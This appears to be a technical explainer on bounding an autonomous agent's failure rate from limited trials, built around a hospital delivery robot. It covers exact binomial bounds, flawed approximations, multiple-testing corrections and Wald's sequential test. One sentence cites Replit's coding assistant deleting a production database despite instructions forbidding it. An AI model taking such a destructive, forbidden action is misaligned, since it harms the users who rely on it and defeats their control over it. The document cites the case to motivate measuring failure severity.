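# Testing an Autonomous Agent Before Relying on It: Bounds on Failure from Limited Evidence

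## What must be known before relying on an agent

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and programs that issue refunds to customers. Anyone who wants to give an agent a risky task needs to know how often it will fail, and has to work this out from a limited number of tests. Statistics, reliability engineering, formal verification and machine learning all offer methods for doing this. The methods differ in their assumptions, the number of tests they need and the quantity they bound.

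Suppose a hospital must decide whether a robot that carries medicines from its pharmacy to its wards may work unsupervised. The robot has made 50 trial deliveries without a failure, with a member of staff walking behind it. This record is less reassuring than it looks, because a robot that fails on one delivery in twenty would still complete 50 deliveries without a failure about 8% of the time. The standard 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 50 successes, which the next section derives, is nearly 6%. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) makes the same point about software that lands aircraft. Both 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 give a success rate of 100%, but the 200 landings justify much more confidence.

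### What counts as a failure, and where

A trial is one complete attempt at a task, scored as a success or a failure. For the robot, that is one delivery, from loading in the pharmacy to handover on the ward. The scoring rule must be set before the trials start, because reasonable people can score the same run differently. Dei, Gandah and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot*, tested HOSBOT, a robot that moves a cart of supplies, in three European hospitals. In Madrid it completed 19 of 20 navigation runs. In the other run, its path planning failed at an obstacle and someone guided it by hand, which counted as a failure. In Utrecht it completed 15 of 15, although server errors in two of those runs forced someone to type commands into a terminal. Both scores are reasonable measures of whether the navigation works. But a hospital that plans to run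 the robot without an attendant would need to count those two Utrecht runs as failures, which makes the record there 13 of 15.

The number of attempts can be just as hard to define. Kirschling, Rough and Ludwig (2009), in *Determining the feasibility of robotic courier medication delivery in a hospital setting*, ran a robotic courier for medicines in two units of a 471-bed hospital for 125 days. The courier failed on 79 of the runs it started, a rate of 9%. But technical or situational difficulties kept it from starting half of the 1,750 possible runs. A nurse waiting for a delivery may not care whether the robot failed on the way or never left, and if every unstarted run counts as a failure, the rate rises to about 55%.

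Reports of larger totals often omit the number of failures, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. For example, according to mskagency.ru's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026), six robots in two Moscow hospitals made more than 4,500 successful deliveries in three months, 1,170 of them on pharmacy routes. The review *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* reports more than 1.25 million deliveries by the hospital robot Moxi.

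The failure rate is the probability that the agent fails a task drawn from its conditions of use. Those conditions are the range of situations the agent will meet once deployed, and how often each occurs; engineers call this an operational profile. Reliability is one minus the failure rate. If situation $c$ makes up a share $q_c$ of the work, and the agent fails in it with probability $p_c$, then the failure rate is

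$$p = \sum_c q_c\, p_c .$$

Suppose the robot fails on 1 delivery in 1,000 at night and on 1 in 20 during visiting hours. The same robot would have an overall failure rate of 2.55% if half of its deliveries fell in visiting hours, and 0.59% if a tenth did.

For the same reason, it would be a mistake to pool HOSBOT's three pilots into 49 successes out of 52, because that figure would combine conditions that no single hospital had. In Łódź, the robot completed 15 of 17 runs on a path of about 40 metres in a patient-free part of the emergency department. The Madrid pilot added up to ten randomly placed obstacles. In Utrecht, the robot crossed a busy logistics area on runs of 234 metres, at a commanded speed of 1.1 metres per second instead of 0.6.

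### Average reward and reliability

Developers of learning agents usually measure something other than the failure rate. They describe an agent by its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. They score it with a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations or actions to represent what the user wants. A common form is a weighted sum of features of the situation:

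$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

For the delivery robot the features $\phi$ might be "medicine handed over", "minutes late" and "corridor blocked", and the weights $w$ state how much each one matters. The value of a policy, $V_R^{\pi}$, is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy, whose value is $V_R^{*}$:

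$$\text{regret}(\pi) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this quantity policy loss. Their motivating case is a hospital robot that has learned to lift a patient out of bed from demonstrations, recorded examples of a person performing the task. Someone should have a bound on the robot's regret before it touches a patient.

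A small regret does not guarantee a low failure rate. For example, a reward function might give two delivery robots 10 points for a quick delivery, 8 for a slow one and 0 for a failed one.

| | Fast robot | Careful robot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Points per success | 10 | 8 |
| Average reward | 9.5 | 7.92 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 1% |

If the best possible policy would average 9.8 points, the fast robot's regret is 0.3 and the careful robot's is 1.88. The fast robot earns more reward on average but fails five times as often. If the reward function subtracted more than 39.5 points for each failure, the careful robot would have the higher average. Average reward therefore tracks reliability only if the reward function penalizes failure correctly, and a buyer rarely knows what penalty the vendor used.

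*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in trained agents. In one of its tasks, the agent steers a simulated robot past hazards to a goal, and a trial fails if the robot misses the goal or exceeds a safety limit. With slight noise added to its actions, a policy trained with TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, earned an average reward of 26.99 and failed in 12.1% of 10,000 trials. A policy trained with a safety-constrained variant of TRPO earned 21.72 and failed in 3.1%.

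GS and colleagues measure correctness here against a stated requirement. Each trial either meets the requirement or does not, and extra points for speed cannot make up for a collision. The requirement has to cover both the task and the safety limits. In another of their tasks, a TRPO policy failed at the task itself in only 1.5% of trials but broke the safety limit in 99.8%. A requirement that covered only safety would also be inadequate, because an agent that ends every trial immediately never breaks a safety rule but is useless.

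Correctness still counts all failures equally. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that returns a badly formatted answer and one that deletes a user's files have each failed once. One of their cases is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. They measure severity separately, scoring a minor violation 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a grave one 1. They then compute risk as the probability that an agent violates a constraint times the average severity of its violations.

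This formula gives an odd result for the two delivery robots. If the fast robot's five failures are all late trays and the careful robot's one failure is a box of medicine left with the wrong patient, their risks are 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The careful robot therefore looks slightly safer, though few pharmacists would agree. The product is an average, and with these weights one grave error counts the same as four trivial ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep risk out of their overall score for a similar reason, because averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. For a hospital, the simplest remedy is probably to set a separate limit for each grade of failure, with a loose limit for late trays and a far stricter one for medicine left with the wrong patient. Showing that a robot meets the stricter limit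 takes far more evidence.

Rabanser and colleagues also use "reliability" in a wider sense than one minus the failure rate. They include whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with a reworded instruction and states confidence that matches its results. Across 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, these qualities improved much less than accuracy did. The wider sense matters in practice because a hospital can keep a robot away from one lift where it always gets stuck, but can do little about a robot that fails equally often at random.

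### Two ways to decide wrongly

A test can lead to false acceptance, which is approving an agent that does not meet the requirement, or false rejection, which is refusing one that does. Suppose the hospital requires a failure rate of at most 1% (a later section covers how to choose that figure) and approves any robot that completes 50 trials without a failure. A robot with a 5% failure rate has an 8% chance of being approved. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1% meets the requirement but has a 40% chance of failing at least once and being rejected. If the hospital allows one failure in the 50 trials, the 1% robot's chance of rejection drops to 9%, but the 5% robot's chance of approval rises to 28%. With the number of trials fixed, changing the pass mark reduces one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires more or better evidence.

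An efficient test keeps both errors low at little cost. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, who compare their goal to a driver's test, state this as a problem of optimisation. Among all possible tests $T$, find the smallest one for which

$$\Pr[\text{unacceptable agent passes } T] \le \delta_{\text{FA}}, \qquad \Pr[\text{acceptable agent fails } T] \le \delta_{\text{FR}},$$

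where the two limits $\delta$ are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection that the tester will tolerate. In their work an agent is acceptable if its regret stays below a set amount from every starting situation, and the size of the test is the number of questions. The same definition works when the cost comes in trials or demonstrations.

Jiang and Yang define the probability of false acceptance differently, as the probability that this particular agent falls short, given its trial results. Calculating it requires a prior, meaning what one believed about the failure rate before the trials. One of their landing controllers landed safely in 95.7% of its trials, just above the required 95%, but the probability that its true success rate met the requirement was only 0.57. Approving it on its observed success rate would therefore have carried a 0.43 probability of false acceptance.

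They leave false rejection for later work, reasoning that approving a bad controller does more harm than refusing a good one. That is hard to dispute for aircraft. It is less obvious in a hospital, where the alternative to the robot is a person pushing a cart. Dei and colleagues cite studies from the USA, Canada and Germany in which nurses spent 30 to 40% of their time on non-nursing work. If a hospital refuses a good robot, its nurses keep doing the carrying part of that work.

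### Who decides, and what they can see

Several people may have to approve the same robot, each with different information about it. The nurse who hands it a tray decides each time whether to trust it, and knows only how it has behaved on her ward. The hospital that buys it can run trials, but often cannot inspect its internals. GS and colleagues describe vendors who supply a policy as a sealed program or a remote service to protect their intellectual property. The buyer sends in observations, receives actions, and must accept or reject the product on that basis. Their example comes from mobile networks, where operators combine equipment from several vendors and governments increasingly demand proof that automated radio controls are safe. Like the buyer, a regulator may be unable to inspect the internals.

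The developer has the most information about an agent, including its training and reward function, but also has the most to gain from its approval. According to the review that reports Moxi's deliveries, published evidence on mobile robots in clinical laboratories is sparse and often comes from pilots or vendor-led case studies. The review recommends that laboratories check performance on their own premises.

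A tester may have full access to an agent, no access, or something in between. Some agents can report the weights of their reward function. Others can answer questions, such as which of two courses of action they prefer. Many can only act. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who sees only actions can never verify that an agent's values exactly match the user's, although approximate checks are still possible.

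How much any of these people needs to know depends on who will catch the agent's errors. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. An attendant was present for the 50 trial deliveries. If the attendant ever nudged the robot out of a corner and nobody wrote it down, the record overstates how well the robot will do alone.

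Access also determines what kinds of evidence testers can gather. Anyone who can run the robot can count its failures in trials. Earlier knowledge, such as the same model's record in another hospital, can reduce the number of trials needed if the two hospitals are similar enough. A simulator makes trials easier to run and lets testers search for rare failures, but they have to trust the simulator. A formal proof can cover every situation within a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, but someone has to build that model first. If nobody has written down a reward function, experienced staff can demonstrate what a good delivery looks like. If the agent can answer questions about what it would do or prefer, a few well-chosen questions may expose a fault that hundreds of uneventful deliveries would miss.

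## Upper bounds on the failure rate from a fixed number of trials

If a delivery robot's true failure rate is $p$, each delivery succeeds with probability $1-p$. The chance that $n$ deliveries all succeed is then

$$(1-p)^n,$$

provided the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another (a later section deals with trials that break this condition). A robot that fails often is unlikely to produce a long clean record. To get an upper bound, one asks how high $p$ could be before the record becomes implausible, and most testers draw that line at a probability of 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

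$$\bar p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Twenty clean deliveries give a bound of 13.9%, 50 give 5.8% and 299 give 1.0%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at roughly $3/n$. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends it alongside the exact formula. The 3 comes from the logarithm of 0.05, because $0.05^{1/n} = e^{-2.996/n}$ and $e^{-x}$ is close to $1-x$ when $x$ is small. The shortcut overestimates the bound slightly, which makes it cautious. For 50 deliveries it gives 6% instead of 5.8%.

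A hospital planning a test needs the formula the other way round. To show that the failure rate is at most $p^*$, with an accepted chance of error $\delta$ (here 0.05), the number of clean trials must be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p^*)}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Raising the confidence to 99% for the 1% requirement adds far fewer trials, for a total of 459.

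These bounds are one-sided, since a buyer worries only that the failure rate is too high. Many statistics packages report two-sided intervals, which split the 5% error between both ends. Gao and colleagues point out that 20 successes in 20 trials then give a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 16.8%, instead of the one-sided 13.9%. Both figures are correct, but a vendor and a buyer who use different conventions will get different bounds from the same record.

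### When some trials fail

The same reasoning works when the robot has failed $k$ times. The question becomes how high the failure rate could be before $k$ failures or fewer would be implausible. Clopper and Pearson published the answer in 1934. Their upper bound is the value of $\bar p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,\bar p^{\,j}(1-\bar p)^{n-j}=\delta .$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a robot with failure rate $\bar p$ fails at most $k$ times in $n$ independent trials. When $k=0$, only the term $(1-\bar p)^n$ remains, which gives the zero-failure bound. The solution for $\bar p$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which any spreadsheet can compute.

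One failure in 50 deliveries raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%, and two raise it to 12.1%. The HOSBOT pilot in Madrid had one failure in 20 runs, which gives a bound of 21.6%.

This bound is lower than the true failure rate $p$ less than 5% of the time. It falls below $p$ only when the robot fails so few times that a count that low has a probability under 5% at rate $p$. *COIN* (2025), a method that lets a language model answer only some questions to limit its error rate, uses the same bound and includes a formal proof.

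The table below gives the number of trials needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% or 5%. The last column shows how often a good robot would be rejected.

| Failures allowed | Trials for a 1% limit | Trials for a 5% limit | Chance that a robot with a true 1% rate fails the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 473 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 628 | 124 | 13% |

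The robot in the last column fails 1% of the time, a fifth of the 5% limit. It still fails the "no failures in 59 trials" test almost half the time, because $0.99^{59}$ is only 0.55. All three tests give a robot that fails at exactly 5% at most a 5% chance of passing, so they protect the hospital from bad robots equally well. The longest test, with 65 more trials, gives good robots a better chance of passing. The same problem arises with the stricter limit. A robot that fails once in 1,000 deliveries has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299, but only about a 3% chance of failing more than twice in 628.

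The closer a robot's failure rate is to the limit, the more trials it takes to show that the rate is below it. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues calculated that 45 trials are enough if there are no failures, 306 if there are 10, and 2,275 if there are 100. In the last case, the observed failure rate is 4.4%.

A hospital has to choose its row of the table before the trials start. Suppose it plans on 299 clean runs, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 473. A robot with a 1% failure rate now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn that a tester who sets the counts or the acceptance rule after seeing results has to recalculate the error rate. The next section covers tests that allow for checking results partway through.

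### Why approximations mislead near zero

Textbooks often teach a simpler interval, named after Wald. With $\hat p = k/n$ for the observed failure rate, it is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} .$$

The Wald interval works tolerably when an agent fails about half the time. For 10 failures in 20 trials, its margin is 22 percentage points either way. But for an agent with no failures the margin is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even after a single trial. With one failure in 20, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, whereas the exact two-sided interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. The Wald formula uses the observed failure rate to calculate the margin of error, so a lucky record makes both the failure rate and the uncertainty look small.

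Wilson's interval avoids this by calculating the margin from each candidate for the true rate instead. Its endpoints are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a two-sided 95% interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests a system that generates and trains robot policies, uses it to show how little 10 trials establish. Ten successes out of 10 give a success rate between 72% and 100%, and seven out of 10 give anything from 40% to 89%.

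Wilson's interval is a large improvement, but it still approximates the number of failures with a symmetric bell curve. The true distribution is lopsided near zero because the count can't be negative. The error matters for a one-sided acceptance test, where $z = 1.645$. With no failures, Wilson's upper bound is $2.71/(n+2.71)$, which falls to 1% after 268 clean deliveries instead of 299. But a robot that fails on 1% of deliveries has a 6.8% chance of completing 268 without a failure, so a hospital using Wilson's bound would approve such robots more often than the 5% it had agreed to.

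Gao and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval when success rates are near 0 or 1. But Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, list Wald's and Wilson's intervals among the methods that are not guaranteed to reach their stated confidence, and use what amounts to the Clopper–Pearson bound instead. Wilson's interval is probably good enough for comparing success rates in a research paper, but there is little reason not to use the exact bound when approving a robot, since it takes no more effort to compute.

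The exact bound is conservative because failures come in whole numbers. A test can allow one failure or two but nothing in between, so its real error rate is usually somewhat below the stated one. Vincent and colleagues note that no method can improve on the exact bound without deliberately adding randomness to the result. A hospital would have trouble explaining to a vendor that its robot had failed because of a random draw.

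### What "95% confidence" means

After 50 clean deliveries, it is tempting to say that there is a 95% chance that the robot's failure rate is below 5.8%. That is a misreading. The confidence level describes the method: over many uses, at least 95% of the bounds it produces are correct. In the expression

$$\Pr[\,p \le \bar p\,] \ge 0.95$$

the failure rate $p$ is a fixed number, and the bound $\bar p$ is what varies from one set of trials to the next.

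The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose a supplier ships a large batch of robots that each fail on exactly 6% of deliveries, and a hospital gives each one 50 trials. About 4.5% of the robots finish without a failure and receive an upper bound of 5.8%, which is too low. The rest fail at least once and receive a bound of 9.1% or more, which is correct. The method is therefore right for more than 95% of the robots, even though it is wrong for every robot with a clean record.

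If every robot in the batch failed on 1% of deliveries instead, the 5.8% bound would be correct for every clean record. So the chance that a particular robot's failure rate lies below its bound depends on what kinds of robots are tested. Stating that chance requires a prior, which Jiang and Yang supplied for their landing controllers. A later section explains how to supply one.

Vincent and colleagues tested the correct interpretation directly, using simulated robots with fixed policies. They calculated each bound from a batch of 100 runs, repeated this 1,000 times with fresh batches, and compared the 1,000 bounds with the true value, estimated from 10,000 further runs. They had set the error rate at 20%, and no more than 20% of the bounds were too low.

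They also checked how often a test approves bad agents. The agents were 20 random sequences of movements for a simulated four-legged robot, and a run succeeded if the robot's body stayed within a set range of heights. The requirement was a 70% success rate at 80% confidence, so a sequence passed if it failed at most once in 10 runs. Sequences whose true success rate was below 70% passed less than 20% of the time, as the theory predicts. But with only 10 runs, a good agent can easily fail the test. By the same formula, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 38% chance of passing, which rises to 91% with 100 runs.

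### Scores that are not pass or fail

A hospital may also want to bound a quantity such as delivery time. If every score must lie between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true average $\mu$ from the observed average $\hat\mu$:

$$\mu \le \hat\mu + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For a reward, where the worry is a low average, one subtracts the same margin. The inequality holds for any distribution of scores within the range, but because it is so general, it needs many trials to give a tight bound. It also applies to failure rates if each failure is scored 1 and each success 0. After 299 trials without a failure, the Hoeffding bound on the failure rate is 7.1%, compared with 1% from the exact method. Lowering the Hoeffding bound to 1% takes 14,979 trials without a failure.

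The margin also grows with the assumed range of rewards, even if the agent never gets near either end. GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average reward of their trained agents. For the safety-constrained agent that averaged 21.72, the lower bound after 10,000 runs was −278.27. A margin of 300 points after that many runs implies an assumed range about 20,000 points wide. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 36 million runs. In a running task where a similar agent averaged 2,881, the same margin gave a more useful lower bound of 2,581.

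An average can also hide the slow deliveries that matter most. Vincent and colleagues therefore bound two other measures, both borrowed from finance. The value-at-risk at level $\tau$ is the smallest cost $y$ that at least a share $\tau$ of runs do not exceed:

$$\text{VaR}_\tau = \inf\{\,y : \Pr[J \le y] \ge \tau\,\},$$

where $J$ is the cost of a run. If 90% of deliveries take 12 minutes or less, and no shorter time would do, the 90% value-at-risk is 12 minutes.

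The bound is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ observed costs, where $k$ is the smallest number for which a binomial count with $n$ trials and success probability $\tau$ has at least a $1-\delta$ chance of being below $k$. Bounding the 90% value-at-risk at 95% confidence requires at least 29 deliveries. With exactly 29, the bound is the longest time observed, and with 50 it is the second-longest. For the 99% value-at-risk, the minimum is 299 deliveries, the same as in the zero-failure test, because showing that 99% of deliveries arrive within 20 minutes is the same as showing that at most 1% fail to.

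Value-at-risk does not measure how bad the worst cases are. Two robots can have the same 90% value-at-risk even if one takes 25 minutes for its slowest deliveries and the other takes five hours. The conditional value-at-risk, $\text{CVaR}_\tau$, measures this by averaging the outcomes of the worst fraction $1-\tau$ of runs. At 90%, it is the average time of the slowest tenth of deliveries.

Bounding it requires a known maximum cost, because otherwise a very rare but enormous delay could push the average up without appearing in any test. The hospital might set the maximum at 60 minutes, after which staff fetch the medicine themselves. The bound of Vincent and colleagues then adds a pessimistic allowance to the observed data. Its size is

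$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is 3.9% for 1,000 deliveries at 95% confidence. To bound the average of the slowest 10%, one assumes that 3.9% of all deliveries take the full 60 minutes and fills the other 6.1% with the slowest times observed. The method needs at least 150 runs for the 90% level and 14,979 for the 99% level. In the simulations with 100 runs, the bounds on value-at-risk and failure rate were quite tight, while those on the average and the conditional value-at-risk were looser.

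All of these bounds describe the process that produced the runs. If the runs come from a simulator, the bound applies to the simulated robot, and Vincent and colleagues accept that no simulator matches reality exactly. If the real failure rate is at most $\alpha$ higher than the simulated one, they correct for the difference by adding $\alpha$ to the bound. With 299 clean simulated deliveries and an $\alpha$ of 2 percentage points, the bound on the real failure rate is 3%. More simulated runs cannot bring it below 2%. One must also justify the choice of $\alpha$, which Vincent and colleagues admit may be hard.

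### Certifying a sealed agent under many conditions

CORE-RL, the procedure of GS and colleagues, turns these bounds into an acceptance test for sealed agents. The buyer defines the goal, the safety cost of each step, and a budget $d$ for the total safety cost. A run fails if the agent misses the goal or exceeds the budget. The buyer runs the agent many times, computes the Clopper–Pearson bound, and accepts it only if the bound is at or below a chosen limit.

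GS and colleagues tried this on 12 agents in simulation, using four learning algorithms on each of three tasks. PPO is a standard algorithm like TRPO, and the "Lagrangian" versions of both add a penalty for safety costs during training. Each agent made 10,000 runs per condition, with a safety budget of 100, a failure limit of 5% and 90% confidence. These were the upper bounds on the failure rate without any added noise:

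| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot running | 99.3% | 81.8% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| Car reaching a goal | 20.4% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 5.1% |
| Simple robot reaching a goal | 11.3% | 8.4% | 13.1% | 3.3% |

Only two of the 12 passed. The combined definition of failure changed some of the verdicts. The PPO car always reached its goal but exceeded its safety budget in 19.5% of runs. The PPO-Lagrangian car would have passed a check on safety alone, with a bound of 4.2%, but it missed the goal in 10.1% of runs.

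GS and colleagues then disturbed the agents' sensor readings and actions. In each of the two grids of random noise, both disturbances had three strengths (0, 0.05 and 0.10 relative to the normal range), giving nine combinations. They define an agent's operational design domain, the engineering term for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, as the combinations in which the agent passes. The TRPO-Lagrangian agent on the simple robot coped well with errors in its movements but badly with errors in its sensors. It failed in 3.0% of runs with bell-curve noise of 0.10 in its actions, but noise of 0.05 in its sensor readings raised the failure rate to 38.9%. A hospital whose robot had a similar result would want to know how often fingerprints and glare affect the robot's cameras.

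These figures depend heavily on the safety budget. In a third grid, where GS and colleagues used small bounded disturbances meant to imitate an attack, the same agent's bound averaged 3.3% over the nine combinations with a budget of 100, 19.9% with a budget of 50, and 47.5% with a budget of 25. GS and colleagues also trained only one agent per algorithm and task, 12 in all, so the results can't show that one algorithm is generally safer than another.

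Testing nine conditions gives an agent nine chances to pass by luck. If each bound had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was wrong. GS and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the conditions. Each bound gets an error rate of 1.1%, which keeps the chance that any of the nine is wrong at or below 10%.

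In the car task, this correction decided the outcome. Without noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian car failed in 460 of its 10,000 runs. An uncorrected 90% bound would be about 4.9%, and the car would pass. The corrected bound was 5.1%, so it did not pass. The same car passed when noise of 0.05 disturbed its actions, with 444 failures and a bound of 4.93%. The noise probably did not make it safer, because a difference of 16 failures is well within chance, and the undisturbed car failed 481 times when GS and colleagues ran it again as part of another grid. This agent is so close to the limit that chance partly determines which conditions its map shows as safe.

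The hospital needs no correction if it approves a robot only when the robot passes in all nine conditions. To be approved, a robot that is unsafe in at least one condition would have to pass the test for that condition, and the chance of that is already at most $\delta$. But if the hospital lets the robot work in whichever conditions it happened to pass, it is selecting the favourable results and needs the correction. GS and colleagues select results this way, and they correct within each grid of conditions for each agent. A buyer who also picks the best of several agents would have to correct for that choice too.

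Vincent and colleagues use a thought experiment to show the danger of choosing the policy with the lowest bound. If someone tests 100 identical policies and computes a bound for each, the lowest bound comes from the luckiest set of runs. With $m$ candidates, the confidence in the chosen bound can fall from $1-\delta$ to $(1-\delta)^m$. For 20 candidates at 80% confidence, that is about 1%, and restoring 80% requires each separate bound to hold with 98.9% confidence. They tested this with 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain weight and slipperiness, with 30 runs per plan. The uncorrected bound on the chosen plan fell short of 80% confidence, and the corrected one reached it.

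A hospital choosing among five delivery robots can keep the chance that any of its bounds is wrong to at most 5% by allowing a 1% chance for each robot. Showing that a robot's failure rate is at most 1% then takes 459 deliveries without a failure instead of 299, or 2,295 for all five robots.

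## Testing until the evidence is sufficient

A hospital that fixes the number of trials in advance will often run too many or too few. If the robot loses its way on three of its first ten deliveries, the remaining trials are a waste of time. If it fails once near the end, the hospital may want a few dozen more deliveries before deciding. But if the hospital uses the bounds of the previous section, checking the results after every delivery and stopping once they look good enough raises the chance of approving a bad robot.

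### What goes wrong when testers peek

The three plans from the previous section for a 5% limit allow no failures in 59 deliveries, one in 93 or two in 124. If the hospital watches the results and accepts whichever pass comes first, a robot that fails 5% of the time gets three chances to pass. The probability that it first passes at 59 deliveries is 4.9%, at 93 it is 2.6% and at 124 it is 1.8%, for a total of 9.3%. Every further extension adds to the total, and a hospital that kept extending the test without limit would be certain to approve this robot eventually.

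The same thing happens in any test that allows a 5% error. *Sequential Analysis* reports figures from Armitage and colleagues (1969) showing that the error rate rises to 14.2% after five equally spaced looks at the data, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found nearly the same in 20,000 simulated studies that compared two groups of pupils with no real difference between them. With 100 looks, 37.6% of the studies found a difference at some point.

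Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated the problem for AI agents that play poker. They built 2,000 sets of results in which the agent had no advantage, then checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards. In 61% of the sets, the interval excluded zero at some point within 5,000 hands. Half of these false findings came within the first 59 hands.

Checking the results during a test and stopping when they look good makes an agent seem more reliable than it is, because the tester can stop during a lucky streak and miss the failures that would have followed. Checking early doesn't cause this problem if it can only lead to rejection. For example, a hospital that requires 59 deliveries without a failure can safely stop at the first failure, because the robot can no longer pass.

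### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test that allows a decision after any trial. The tester picks two failure rates, one clearly good and one clearly bad, and keeps track of how much better the good rate explains the results. For rates of 1% and 5%, a record of $s$ successes and $k$ failures has the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.01}{0.05}\right)^{k}.$$

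Each success multiplies the ratio by about 1.042, because a good robot succeeds slightly more often than a bad one. Each failure divides it by 5, because a bad robot fails five times as often. The two limits come from the error rates that the tester will tolerate, as the lecture notes *Sequential AcceptanceTesting* set out:

$$\text{accept if } \Lambda \ge \frac{1-\delta_{\text{FR}}}{\delta_{\text{FA}}}, \qquad \text{reject if } \Lambda \le \frac{\delta_{\text{FR}}}{1-\delta_{\text{FA}}}.$$

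The hospital uses the sequential probability ratio test and sets the chances of false acceptance and false rejection at 5% each. It accepts the robot if the likelihood ratio in the robot's favor reaches 19, rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs another delivery.

The limit of 19 works because the good robot is at least 19 times as likely as the bad one to produce any given record that ends in acceptance. The good robot's total chance of acceptance is at most 1, so the bad robot's is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. This argument holds whenever the test stops, so checking after every delivery does not weaken the bound.

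The likelihood ratio reaches 19 after 72 successes in a row, since $\ln 19 / \ln(0.99/0.95) = 71.4$. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by about 39, since $\ln 5/\ln(0.99/0.95) = 39.0$. A robot with one failure therefore needs 111 successes, and one with two failures needs 150. The hospital rejects the robot if a second failure comes within the first 8 deliveries, a third within the first 48, or a fourth within the first 88.

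A faultless robot needs 13 more deliveries under this test than under the fixed plan of 59. In return, a good robot can fail a delivery and still pass. The table compares these two tests with a longer fixed plan that also lets a good robot pass after a failure. In the table, both fixed plans stop as soon as the robot has failed too often to pass.

| | No failures in 59 | At most 4 failures in 181 | Wald's test |
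|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a robot with a 5% failure rate | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Chance of rejecting a robot with a 1% failure rate | 45% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Average trials for the 1% robot | 45 | 180 | about 110 |
| Average trials for the 5% robot | 19 | 98 | about 80 |

The 59-trial plan needs the fewest trials, but it rejects nearly half of the good robots. Wald's test rejects about 3% of them, and needs far fewer trials on average than a fixed plan that rejects about as few. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer trials on average, if the robot's failure rate is exactly one of the two chosen values.

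A robot whose failure rate lies between the two values takes longer to test. If it fails on 2.5% of deliveries, the effects of its successes and failures on the ratio roughly cancel out. The test then takes about 160 trials on average and approves the robot slightly more than half the time. The test has no maximum length, so a hospital with a limited budget needs to decide in advance what to do if the money runs out before the test ends. The safest choice is to treat an unfinished test as a refusal.

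### Evidence as winnings in a fair bet

Newer methods don't require the tester to name one good and one bad failure rate. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains them as a betting game. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the robot fails on at least 5% of deliveries. Before each delivery, they choose a bet and stake all their money on it. Each bet must return at most $1 on average per dollar staked if the claim is true. The amount they hold is called an e-value, and a larger e-value is stronger evidence that the claim is false.

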